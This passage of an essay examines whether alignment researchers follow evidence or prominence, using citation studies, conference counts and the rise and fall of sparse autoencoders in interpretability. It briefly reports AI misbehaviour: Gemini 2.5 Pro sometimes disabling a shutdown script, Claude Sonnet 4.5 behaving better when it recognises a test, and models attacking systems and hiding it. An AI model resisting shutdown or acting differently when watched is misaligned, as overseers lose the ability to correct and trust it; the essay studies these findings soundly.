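These simulations show that the process is possible, but not how common it is. AI companies also have more mixed interests than a company selling one drug. They benefit from methods that are cheap and make their products more useful, but a method that fails badly could harm them badly too. The closest parallel to the drug case is the choice of test. If a company can measure quickly whether a model behaves well in conversation, but would need years to learn whether it stays trustworthy in unfamiliar situations, it has a reason to support researchers who accept the quick measure.

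### Who talks to whom

Even when researchers share all their data, a group can abandon a good idea too early. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, first published in 2007, the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists who use whichever of two options looks better and learn from their own and their colleagues' results. If the better option happens to produce poor results early on and everyone hears about them, everyone may drop it, and then nobody collects the data that would reveal the mistake. If results spread more slowly, some scientists keep trying the better option long enough for its advantage to show.

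When ten researchers chose between an option that succeeds 50 percent of the time and one that succeeds 50.1 percent of the time, they had an 89 percent chance of settling on the better one if everyone shared results with everyone else. That chance rose to 97 percent when each researcher shared with only two neighbours, but less connected groups took longer to reach agreement.

This result depends heavily on the problem being hard. Later simulations with other settings found that the benefit often disappears, and that reducing communication is usually bad advice. Zollman (2025) also concludes that a network's structure has no simple relationship to what its members come to believe. The models are therefore a poor reason for alignment researchers to stop sharing results. They do show why a lack of recent evidence for an unpopular approach is only weak evidence against it, since people may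 have stopped testing it.

The best empirical evidence on this comes from biomedicine. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) examined 51,292 published claims that a drug increases or decreases the activity of a human gene. They compared the claims with a huge set of experiments run by robots, rather than by researchers whose reputations and expectations could bias the results. They counted a claim as replicated if the experiments found an effect in the same direction.

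Two papers on the same claim agreed 98.9 percent of the time if they shared at least one author and 88.9 percent of the time if they shared none. The extra agreement did not mean the claims were more accurate. Among 2,493 claims supported by several papers, the odds of replication were 64 percent lower in the most centralised communities, where a few authors wrote many of the papers, than in the least centralised. The odds were about six times as high for claims whose papers shared the fewest authors as for those whose papers shared the most. The difference was about as large for overlap in methods.

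Claims with more support still replicated more often. Claims from single papers replicated 19 percent more often than chance would predict, while those with the strongest support, from about seven papers on average, replicated 45.5 percent more often. But when a centralised community produced all the support for a popular claim, the claim was about as likely to replicate as one from a single paper. This resembles the opening example, where nine copied endorsements added nothing to the first.

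The study did not assign claims to communities at random, so centralisation may not have caused the difference. For example, small, close-knit groups may study effects that are harder to reproduce. Drug experiments also have clearer right answers than many questions in alignment. Still, the study checked scientific agreement against outside evidence on a large scale, and nobody appears to have done anything similar for alignment.

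### Why following prominent researchers can make sense

A good track record is evidence too. Suppose 90 percent of one laboratory's surprising results hold up, compared with 60 percent of another's. A reader without time to check a new result should trust it more if it comes from the first laboratory.

In *The Role of the Matthew Effect in Science*, Strevens defends the effect by arguing that eminent scientists supply this kind of trust along with their findings. If Strevens is right, the laureates Zuckerman interviewed may have thought the system unfair because they compared only the discoveries, not the trust that came with them.

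The argument justifies giving a reliable name some weight once, but not counting everyone who trusted that name as further evidence. If fifty researchers cite a result because 90 percent of the laboratory's results hold up, a reader who already knows that record learns nothing more from the citations. Each researcher may have acted sensibly, as everyone in a cascade does, but an outsider who counts their opinions as independent becomes far too confident.

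Deferring to researchers because of their track records also makes sense only if those records reflect ability, but in Heesen's model luck can produce scientific stars as easily as competence can. Heesen argues that concentrating attention on stars benefits science if most of them are competent but not if most are lucky, and that it is impossible to tell which is the case.

Suppose one researcher in ten is excellent and has a 20 percent chance of a major result each year, while the others have a 5 percent chance. Among those who have a major result in a given year, only 31 percent are excellent. That share rises to 64 percent among those who have one two years in a row, and to 88 percent after three years. A long record is therefore quite informative if the successes are independent.

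But suppose a first success brings so much money, staff and attention that anyone who has had one gets a 20 percent chance of another each year. Readers then can't learn from further successes who was excellent to start with, so the figure stays at 31 percent. They may still be right to expect good work from these stars, who now have the resources to produce it. But that wouldn't mean the stars have better judgement about questions their resources don't help with, such as which research direction will matter in ten years.

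Concentrated attention has other benefits. Merton wrote of the "focalizing function" of eminent scientists, who draw others' attention to important problems. When many alignment researchers use the same models and tests, they can compare their results directly and build on one another's tools. Famous claims also attract people who want to check or refute them, as when Nanda repeated Anthropic's main sparse autoencoder experiment on a different model. An obscure claim may survive only because nobody has tested it. Attention therefore improves the evidence when it leads to new tests, but people who repeat a claim without testing it only make agreement look stronger.

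### Is alignment research too insular?

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* (2025) makes the fullest case that alignment researchers mistake familiarity for evidence. It describes a field whose members often live near one another in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, share friends and partners, and move between companies, nonprofits and funders. It warns that people in such a close-knit field may mistake groupthink for truth, and that a few ideas may dominate the field's priorities.

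Much of the money comes from a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. The largest funder the article names is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's primary funder. This gives Transformer a reason to go easy on Coefficient Giving, though the article does criticise the network it supports.

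One of its examples is research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The article quotes a 2025 paper that compares this research with studies of ape language in the 1970s, when researchers' hopes led them to read too much into the animals' behaviour. According to the paper, most of the scheming studies came from a small set of overlapping authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. Overlapping authorship went with poorer replication in Danchev's data, so it is a reason to want independent tests, but it is not evidence that scheming isn't real. The 2025 critique also covers only work published by then.

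In the same article, a former OpenAI employee who spoke anonymously said that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers and blog posts, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look. Researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get permission to publish. A former OpenAI researcher said the bar was "much, much lower" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. If other companies do the same, several could publish encouraging results on a question while each holds back discouraging ones, and to outsiders this would look like independent agreement.

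Insularity has a practical defence. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that working with someone he already knows is much easier than vetting a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in research on the newest models. That delay is a good reason to share results quickly, but a weaker reason to skip outside criticism, which can also come quickly once a paper is online.

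The article relies on interviews and examples, so it can't show how much of the field's agreement comes from copying. Close personal ties may make criticism easier, because people are often franker with a friend than with a stranger. The article also understates how divided the field is, since its own sources include alignment researchers who criticise the companies, the forums and one another.

### Reasoning inside the companies

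Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, has argued that working at an AI company badly distorts how people think about safety. Gao says that employees have incentives to improve the product and to avoid thinking hard about how a method that seems to work now might eventually fail. In Gao's view, they also trust what they can observe too much compared with abstract arguments, overestimate the value of inside knowledge, and dismiss work done elsewhere.

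As evidence, Gao says that typical company employees often underestimate both how fast AI will improve and how alarming its alignment failures will be. This is one insider's impression, not backed by a count of forecasts. Someone replied that many people outside the companies also underestimate AI progress. Another commenter agreed with Gao but said that outsiders can't easily judge how large the distortion is, and that company employees could say much the same about LessWrong. Gao accepted that LessWrong has its own distortions, roughly in the opposite direction, though he considers it much closer to sane. He recommends spending time in both places and trying to correct for the distortions of each.

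Shared distortions greatly reduce how much a group's agreement is worth. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity, such as the chance that a method will still work on much stronger models, and their errors have an average correlation of ρ. The average of their estimates is then only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. If 100 colleagues' errors have a correlation of 0.3, their combined estimate is about as good as that of three independent people. Asking a thousand colleagues would hardly help. Asking a few people whose errors have different causes would help much more, which is a good reason to follow Gao's advice even if neither companies nor forums are free of bias.

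Nobody has measured this correlation in alignment. One could ask employees of different companies, academics and independent researchers for forecasts that will resolve within a year or two, then check whether people in the same group tend to be wrong in the same direction.

### Signs of real convergence

Separate origins are one sign that the evidence for a claim is independent. If twenty papers support a claim but all trace it back to the same experiment, the claim has been tested once. If five of them report new experiments, it may have been tested five times, though *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* warns that even repeated confirmation does not guarantee that a field is approaching the truth. New experiments count for more when they use different software, models and measures of success, because a single flaw is then less likely to explain all their results.

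Agreement is also stronger evidence when researchers reached the result before they knew that others had. The sparse autoencoder papers of 2023 appeared within three weeks of each other, so neither group could have copied the other's finished paper. But the group outside Anthropic was following up a suggestion from Anthropic, and the two groups had been in contact. Because they ran separate experiments, their agreement is good evidence that the method produces interpretable features on the models they tested, but much weaker evidence that interpretable features were the right thing to look for.

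Total agreement on a hard question is a reason for suspicion. If ten independent judges are each right 60 percent of the time, they will all give the same answer only 0.6 percent of the time. Even if each is right 80 percent of the time, they will be unanimous only about 11 percent of the time. Unanimity is reassuring when the evidence is clear enough that nearly anyone would read it correctly, but when the evidence is weak, it suggests that people have influenced one another or that dissenters have kept quiet or left.

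Conclusions are also more informative when people have something to lose by reporting them. If a company reports that its own method fails, or a long-standing critic of an approach becomes convinced that it works, reputation and self-interest are less likely to explain the conclusion. A company's endorsement of a method it already sells is only weak evidence.

Danchev and colleagues' measure of independence could quantify some of these signs. For each pair of papers on a claim, they divided the number of shared authors by the number of distinct authors. If one paper has four authors, another has five and three people wrote both, the overlap is 3/6, or 50 percent. The independence score is one minus the average overlap across all pairs. A version for alignment should also compare employers, funders, mentors, test sets and the models studied, because two papers with no shared authors may still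 come from colleagues who ran the same test.

The easiest way to detect copying is to ask people what they think before they know what others think. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that patients seeking a second opinion consider not telling the second doctor what the first one said. Similarly, a conference or funder could ask researchers to write down how likely they think a claim is, what evidence persuaded them and what would change their minds, before showing them one another's answers. If their private estimates ranged from 20 to 90 percent while nearly everyone cited the claim as established, much of the public agreement would be copying. If people with different employers and methods privately gave similar estimates for different reasons, their agreement would deserve much more weight.

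## Did evidence or prominence drive the turn to research on existing AI models?

Evidence probably explains much of the turn to existing AI models, because capable language models let researchers run experiments that were impossible before. Prominence seems to have had more influence on which methods they chose. Many researchers took up sparse autoencoders before anyone had shown that they beat simpler methods, and critics cited Google DeepMind's poor results with them in 2025 more readily than earlier warnings from lesser-known researchers. But nobody has tracked researchers' opinions closely enough to be sure of either point.

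### Two accounts of the same years

On the evidence account, prosaic alignment grew because it began to produce results. For example, alignment researchers had long worried that an AI system might behave well only because it recognised a test. They could only reason about this problem until systems became capable of it, but by 2025 they could measure it. Anthropic's existing tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 found misaligned behaviour 0 percent of the time, which seemed suspiciously low. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for test awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Some of that rise could be a side effect of interfering with the model, but researchers could not have derived the figure from theorems about idealised agents. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, uses this case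 to argue that better models let researchers study new questions experimentally.

On the prominence account, research on existing models gained attention because prominent companies did it. Newcomers learned the field from company papers, looked for mentors who worked on the same topics and prepared for jobs that needed the same skills, so agent foundations received a smaller share of the field's attention even though no one had refuted it.

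The timing of the shift can't show whether evidence or prominence drove it, because OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gave the public a far more capable model to study and made the company famous at the same time.

The evidence and prominence explanations predict different things about particular methods. If researchers follow evidence, a method should gain users after it does something simpler methods can't, and lose them after it fails, regardless of who reports the result. Topics that the AI companies ignore should also grow once better models make them testable. If researchers follow prominence, a method should spread as soon as a famous team adopts it, keep its users despite bad results from unknown authors, and lose them when a famous team gives it up.

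Urgency could also have caused the turn. DeepMind's interpretability team thinks AI as capable as people might arrive within two to five years, and it particularly values research that will be useful by then. Anyone who believes this has a reason to study current models, even if they expect theory to give a deeper understanding in the long run. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* replied that Newton and Darwin could never have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that researchers who insist on useful results within ten years will miss the most important breakthroughs.

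### What the conference papers show

The 2026 dataset of papers at three machine-learning conferences includes yearly counts of safety research:

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety papers as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
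| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, before NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers rose almost eightfold between 2022 and 2024, while the total number of accepted papers less than doubled. Over the whole period, 657 safety papers were about interpretability, 457 about alignment training and 27 about agent foundations.

Conference counts understate theoretical work because most papers at these conferences report experiments on machine-learning systems. Researchers in agent foundations often post on the Alignment Forum instead, or write for readers in mathematics and philosophy. The dataset leaves out preprints, workshop papers and blog posts. It contains just nine papers on control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, and five on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, though alignment researchers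 discuss both topics a great deal. The dataset also lists each paper under only one topic, so a paper on control may appear under monitoring.

From 2020 to 2022, the largest safety topic at these conferences was adversarial robustness, the study of inputs that make a model fail, which is also research on existing models. Theory was never common at these conferences, so their papers don't show a turn away from it. If theory became less common, it did so mainly on forums and at nonprofits, and nobody appears to have counted the topics studied there year by year.

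The share of papers with links to known safety organisations or funders fell from 5 of 9 in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. Papers with such links increased 30-fold, while papers without them increased about 200-fold, from 4 to 804. The 2026 figures exclude 45 papers whose full text the dataset's creators could not retrieve.

If evidence drove the turn, the share would be expected to fall once useful experiments became possible for everyone, because researchers with no ties to the companies or their funders would see that the work was worthwhile and join in. But a fashion would also spread from a few well-known organisations to a much larger number of followers. The fall in the share shows that the organisations didn't pay for or carry out most of the additional work, but it doesn't show whether they inspired it.

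The classifier used only titles and abstracts, so an author who began calling the same research "safety" after the word became popular would add to the count. This weakness affects both readings of the figures.

### Sparse autoencoders before anyone knew whether they were useful

Mechanistic interpretability is a better test, because researchers can compare its methods with simpler ones and the results were mixed. In making the early case for sparse autoencoders, Anthropic (October 2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding", citing one in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Sparse autoencoders were meant to separate such mixtures into features that people could understand.

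Other teams soon followed. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said that scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models was one of its two main goals, and that Anthropic's monthly updates had inspired its own. The start-up Goodfire released *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, a desktop program built on the method. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a popular history of the field, says that tens of millions of dollars came in.

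Yet DeepMind's team later admitted that in the first six months after Anthropic's paper, it had learned little about whether the method would be useful. The team had tried to improve two scores, which measured how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt a model's activations and how few features it needed to do so. Nobody knew how good these scores had to be before the features became useful.

This fits the prominence account, since the method spread before it had proved useful. But someone has to invest in a new method before anyone can test it properly, and Anthropic's paper did offer evidence. Its features were easier to interpret than neurons, and Cunningham's group had found much the same. Researchers' response to negative results is therefore more informative than their response to the first positive ones.

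### Warnings from less prominent authors

Critics objected to interpretability research before the boom started. In August 2023, a few months after Stephen Casper's series on the same subject, the French AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published the LessWrong post *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. Segerie reviewed the ways interpretability was supposed to reduce AI risk and found most of them unconvincing. The arguments were mainly about what interpretability could achieve, so researchers who wanted to see experimental results had some reason to carry on.

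Cunningham and colleagues had themselves reported that their autoencoder's reconstructions lost information. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of short LessWrong posts that began in 2024, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq explained that such losses were worse than they looked. Inserting one of the best available autoencoders into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The damage looked smaller in most papers because they reported it on a linear scale, even though each further improvement in a good model's predictions takes far more computing power than the last.

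Bushnaq thought many people outside interpretability didn't realise this. The comment received 90 karma. Among well-known company researchers, Leo Gao of OpenAI basically agreed, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said it seemed true, though the damage was hard to convert precisely into computing power. Specialists took the criticism seriously even though no famous team had made it, but they kept using the method. Nanda still guessed that autoencoders could be useful despite their errors, and an inaccurate reconstruction doesn't rule that out.

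Researchers next tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful. Farrell and colleagues tried using them to make models forget dangerous knowledge in 2024, and Wu and colleagues tried using them to steer what models wrote in early 2025. Both found that they did no better than existing methods. At about the same time, Heap and colleagues applied autoencoders to networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) includes this among several cases in which interpretability methods produced plausible explanations of random networks. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The autoencoder result means that the usual scores don't distinguish spurious features from real ones, although some features from trained models clearly reflect what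 the model learned.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni and colleagues, appeared in February 2025. It compared classifiers built from autoencoder features with ordinary ones on a wide range of datasets. The autoencoder classifiers rarely did better, and mainly when many of the labels were wrong or, possibly, when there was little data. The paper also noted "surprisingly few negative results" in the literature. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, members of the team described one possible reason. They kept finding promising results for autoencoders that disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong alternative method. They wrote that this was discouraging because they "really wanted SAEs to win". A team with the same hopes that stopped looking for alternatives a little earlier would have published a positive result.

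### Google DeepMind's test

In March 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team reported that it would give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tested whether autoencoders could help detect harmful requests, including those that contained a jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safety training. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

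A linear probe, a simple classifier that uses all of a layer's activations, had an AUC of 0.999 (1 is perfect) on the unfamiliar prompts. Detectors that used only a few autoencoder features did worse, although Smith and colleagues had expected them to cope better with new prompts because they would be less able to fit accidental patterns. A detector with one feature could not fit even the training data well. A detector with about 20 features could, but it lost accuracy on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

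The comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders. One of the autoencoder features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. Smith and colleagues might not have noticed this problem without the autoencoders, and removing such accidental clues before training the detectors probably helped the linear probe too.

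Smith and colleagues found these results disheartening, but said the results alone would not have made them change direction. They also cited the work by Kantamneni, Farrell and Wu, and the lack of convincing successes elsewhere. By their own account, they changed direction because of accumulated evidence, some of it from much less prominent researchers.

But most of that evidence came from researchers who already worked with DeepMind's staff. Kantamneni's project was part of Nanda's group of MATS fellows, and Farrell's paper had a co-author, Arthur Conmy, who also worked on DeepMind's test. Of the three, only Wu's group was clearly separate from DeepMind. Smith and colleagues don't list Heap's study of random networks among the results that changed their minds. Lesser-known researchers may have found it easier to influence DeepMind if they already worked with its staff, much as applicants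 to MATS did better with a referee inside the field. Three cases are too few to show this, however, and tests of usefulness were also more relevant to DeepMind's decision than Heap's test on random networks.

DeepMind's announcement gave readers both the clear result of a careful experiment and the news that a famous team had lost confidence. We can't tell from the size of the reaction whether the rest of the field followed the evidence or the team's prominence, because it would be the same in either case.

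### The charge against Anthropic's leaders and funders

A month after DeepMind's report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay taking the opposite position. He called for much more work on interpretability and hoped for something like a brain scan for AI within five to ten years. People inclined to follow prominent figures now had two conflicting positions to choose from.

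Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott stated the prominence account bluntly in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, May 2025). They wrote that interpretability should receive attention based on its track record, and not primarily on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers".

Hendrycks and Hiscott spend most of their article describing one method after another that caused excitement and then disappointed. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, for instance, the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron seemed to share a clear theme, but the theme vanished when the researchers switched to a different collection of text. In 2023, DeepMind spent months identifying the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, and the explanation worked less well after a slight change to the task's format. Hendrycks and Hiscott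 conclude that the returns from a decade of research have been "roughly nonexistent".

Even if that is right, a poor record would show only that the field received more attention than its results deserved, not that Anthropic and its funders were the reason. Researchers might have overestimated the method on their own, or liked the idea of taking a network apart. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest the latter themselves when they say that mechanistic interpretability attracts people with a taste for neat explanations. Hendrycks also has a stake in the argument, because the article recommends representation engineering, which he helped introduce, as the better alternative.

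The conference data limit how much of the growth Anthropic and grants could have caused directly. Anthropic had authors on 51 safety papers of all kinds, and 120 papers acknowledged money from Open Philanthropy, by far the most frequently credited charitable funder. Even if all of these papers were about interpretability and none overlapped, they would make up 171 of the 657 interpretability papers, or 26 percent. The true share is probably much lower, although the search may have missed some acknowledgements. Any influence over the other three-quarters must have been indirect, through example, reputation or the hope of a later job or grant. Hendrycks and Hiscott may well have meant this indirect influence, which is much harder to measure.

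Even in this article, whose authors think the field defers too much to famous companies, the case against sparse autoencoders rests on DeepMind's announcement. The article opens with the news that DeepMind had deprioritised them and describes DeepMind's experiment, but it doesn't discuss the earlier results by Heap, Farrell, Wu or Kantamneni. The authors may have found DeepMind's verdict the most convincing one to quote.

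### The field after DeepMind's reversal

By August 2025, scepticism about interpretability research was common enough that the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts wrote a defence, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Potts (2025) wrote that it was "an awkward time" for the field because innovation was fast and successes were multiplying, yet people still responded with anything from scepticism to dismissal. Potts described researchers as accustomed to this response, which suggests that DeepMind's report had not created it.

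In December, DeepMind extended its change of direction from one method to its whole interpretability programme. It gave up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and decided to start each project from a practical problem, trying the simplest methods first. In one example from the team's own work, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning, without needing to look inside the network, and found that the model was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

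The team thanked nine people by name for making these points earlier, including Casper, Potts and Lindsey, and also credited Rohin Shah, a DeepMind colleague, with having been right "well before we were". The arguments had been available for years, some of them from prominent people, but the team accepted them only after running its own tests. This supports the evidence account, at least for the people who made the decision. One commenter, apparently Hendrycks since the comment cites his earlier criticisms as the commenter's own, praised the team for changing course openly but called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah.

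Researchers elsewhere did not drop sparse autoencoders when DeepMind did. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built an artificial dataset with known features and found that autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of them. A few months later, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reported that autoencoders can outperform simple methods at steering. It cites a 2025 paper by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, which found that autoencoders steer well if researchers choose the right features. If everyone had simply followed DeepMind, there would have been little reason to continue either kind of work. DeepMind itself still recommended autoencoders for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal signal for whether it knows facts about a person.

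### The return to individual neurons

Sparse autoencoders had seemed necessary because neurons seemed uninterpretable. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues questioned this assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. When they traced how a language model arrived at an answer, they needed no more neurons than autoencoder features to explain it. Some of them worked at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory whose researchers had first published this line of research in November 2025.

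The idea became famous eleven months later, in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 26,000-word essay claiming that most neurons in modern language models are understandable. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a "pole". In preliminary checks of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of poles had one main function, about 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, and the median neuron in Anthropic's paper scored 0 out of 14.

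The comparison exaggerates how much the evidence has changed, because the 2023 studies used different models, weaker tools and stricter definitions. Cammarata counts a neuron that responds to "diy" and "do it yourself" as having one function, because the second meaning developed from the first, and acknowledges that the exact percentage depends on such choices.

Cammarata's account of the earlier evidence is more damaging to the field. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found a circuit in which an image model seemed to store a car feature among neurons for dogs. They presented it as the first example of superposition, the theory that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata now says that they misread the circuit, that they never saw another like it, and that as far as Cammarata knows nobody has published a second one. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report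 in *MIT Technology Review*, the neuron for cats and cars was simply responding to a V shape that both have in common.

If this is right, a large research programme relied partly on an example that hardly anyone had checked, from two researchers who went on to become well known. That fits the prominence account. But there were other reasons to believe in superposition. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* had produced the effect in small networks built for the purpose, and many researchers had seen neurons in language models respond to apparently unrelated text. Cammarata had something to lose by the admission, as did Goodfire, which had built products on sparse autoencoders and withdrawn its demonstration of them in February 2026. But Goodfire is an interpretability company, so it also benefits from good news about interpretability.

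The essay drew a great deal of attention. One researcher called it a major moment in scientific history, and another the most important AI paper of the year, but Potts considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on theory, wrote that researchers still understood less than 0.01 percent of what happens inside the best models.

Arora and colleagues' paper apparently attracted much less attention than the essay, although it had supported part of the same conclusion months earlier. Prominence is one possible reason, since Cammarata had helped to found the field and worked at a well-funded start-up. But Arora's group wasn't obscure, as it included the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt. The essay also made a larger claim, explained why earlier researchers had gone wrong, and let readers browse the neurons of a retrained image model.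 The two works differ too much for a comparison of their reception to show how much Cammarata's prominence mattered.

### What the later neuron experiments found

Goodfire published its main technical evidence a month after the essay, so many people who shared the essay in October had formed their opinion before the results were available. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each piece of text to a few of its many "expert" subnetworks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen experts, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only that description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

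Anthropic followed on 23 November. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron responded to questions about a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron made the model more likely to write "John", because the program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel author is John. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled.

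This new evidence comes from a different method and from the company that had done most to persuade people that neurons were the wrong unit, so it is a better sign of convergence than another Goodfire paper would have been. It still doesn't show that neurons are the best tool for safety work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. DeepMind had turned away from sparse autoencoders partly because of a similar comparison. Neurons do have the advantage that researchers can use them without training anything.

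Five days later, a team unknown on LessWrong published a partial rebuttal, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026). The team pointed out that Goodfire's figure of 92.2 percent came from a single model, and tested 23 open models of different sizes. Larger models needed a smaller share but a larger number of their neurons to keep the loss within the same 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent between the smallest and largest models, while the number of neurons needed for each piece of text rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In Goodfire's model, the share that Goodfire's rule kept rose from about 8 to 18 percent once the count included a subnetwork that is always active.

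These numbers are discouraging for anyone who wants to follow every step in a large model. They don't contradict the claim that each neuron has one main job, because a model that knows more may use more neurons. Within a week of publication, the post had no comments and 1 karma, the value of a newcomer's automatic vote on their own post. It was a short first post that linked to a longer paper elsewhere, so its authors being unknown can't fully explain the lack of attention. But few of the people who had praised the essay can have seen it.

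On 3 December, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change much like DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had moved from trying to understand networks completely to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons were mostly recent observations about models. Models had become better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, so people could learn less by reading it, and several had attacked real computer systems or tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic was not simply following DeepMind, even though its announcement came a year later, because DeepMind had thanked Lindsey for reaching similar conclusions first.

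Better data could show how much researchers outside these companies were following their lead. Someone could count new sparse autoencoder projects each month, dating them by when their code first appeared, since papers take months to write. A drop after the results by Heap, Wu and Kantamneni would suggest that researchers responded to evidence, while a drop only after DeepMind's announcement would suggest that they responded to prominence. The two dates are just weeks apart, so the count would need to be precise. The neuron debate offers an easier test, because inneratom-ai plans to check Cammarata's figure of 90 percent. If the check gives a very different number, researchers could record how many people change their minds before a famous team repeats the result.
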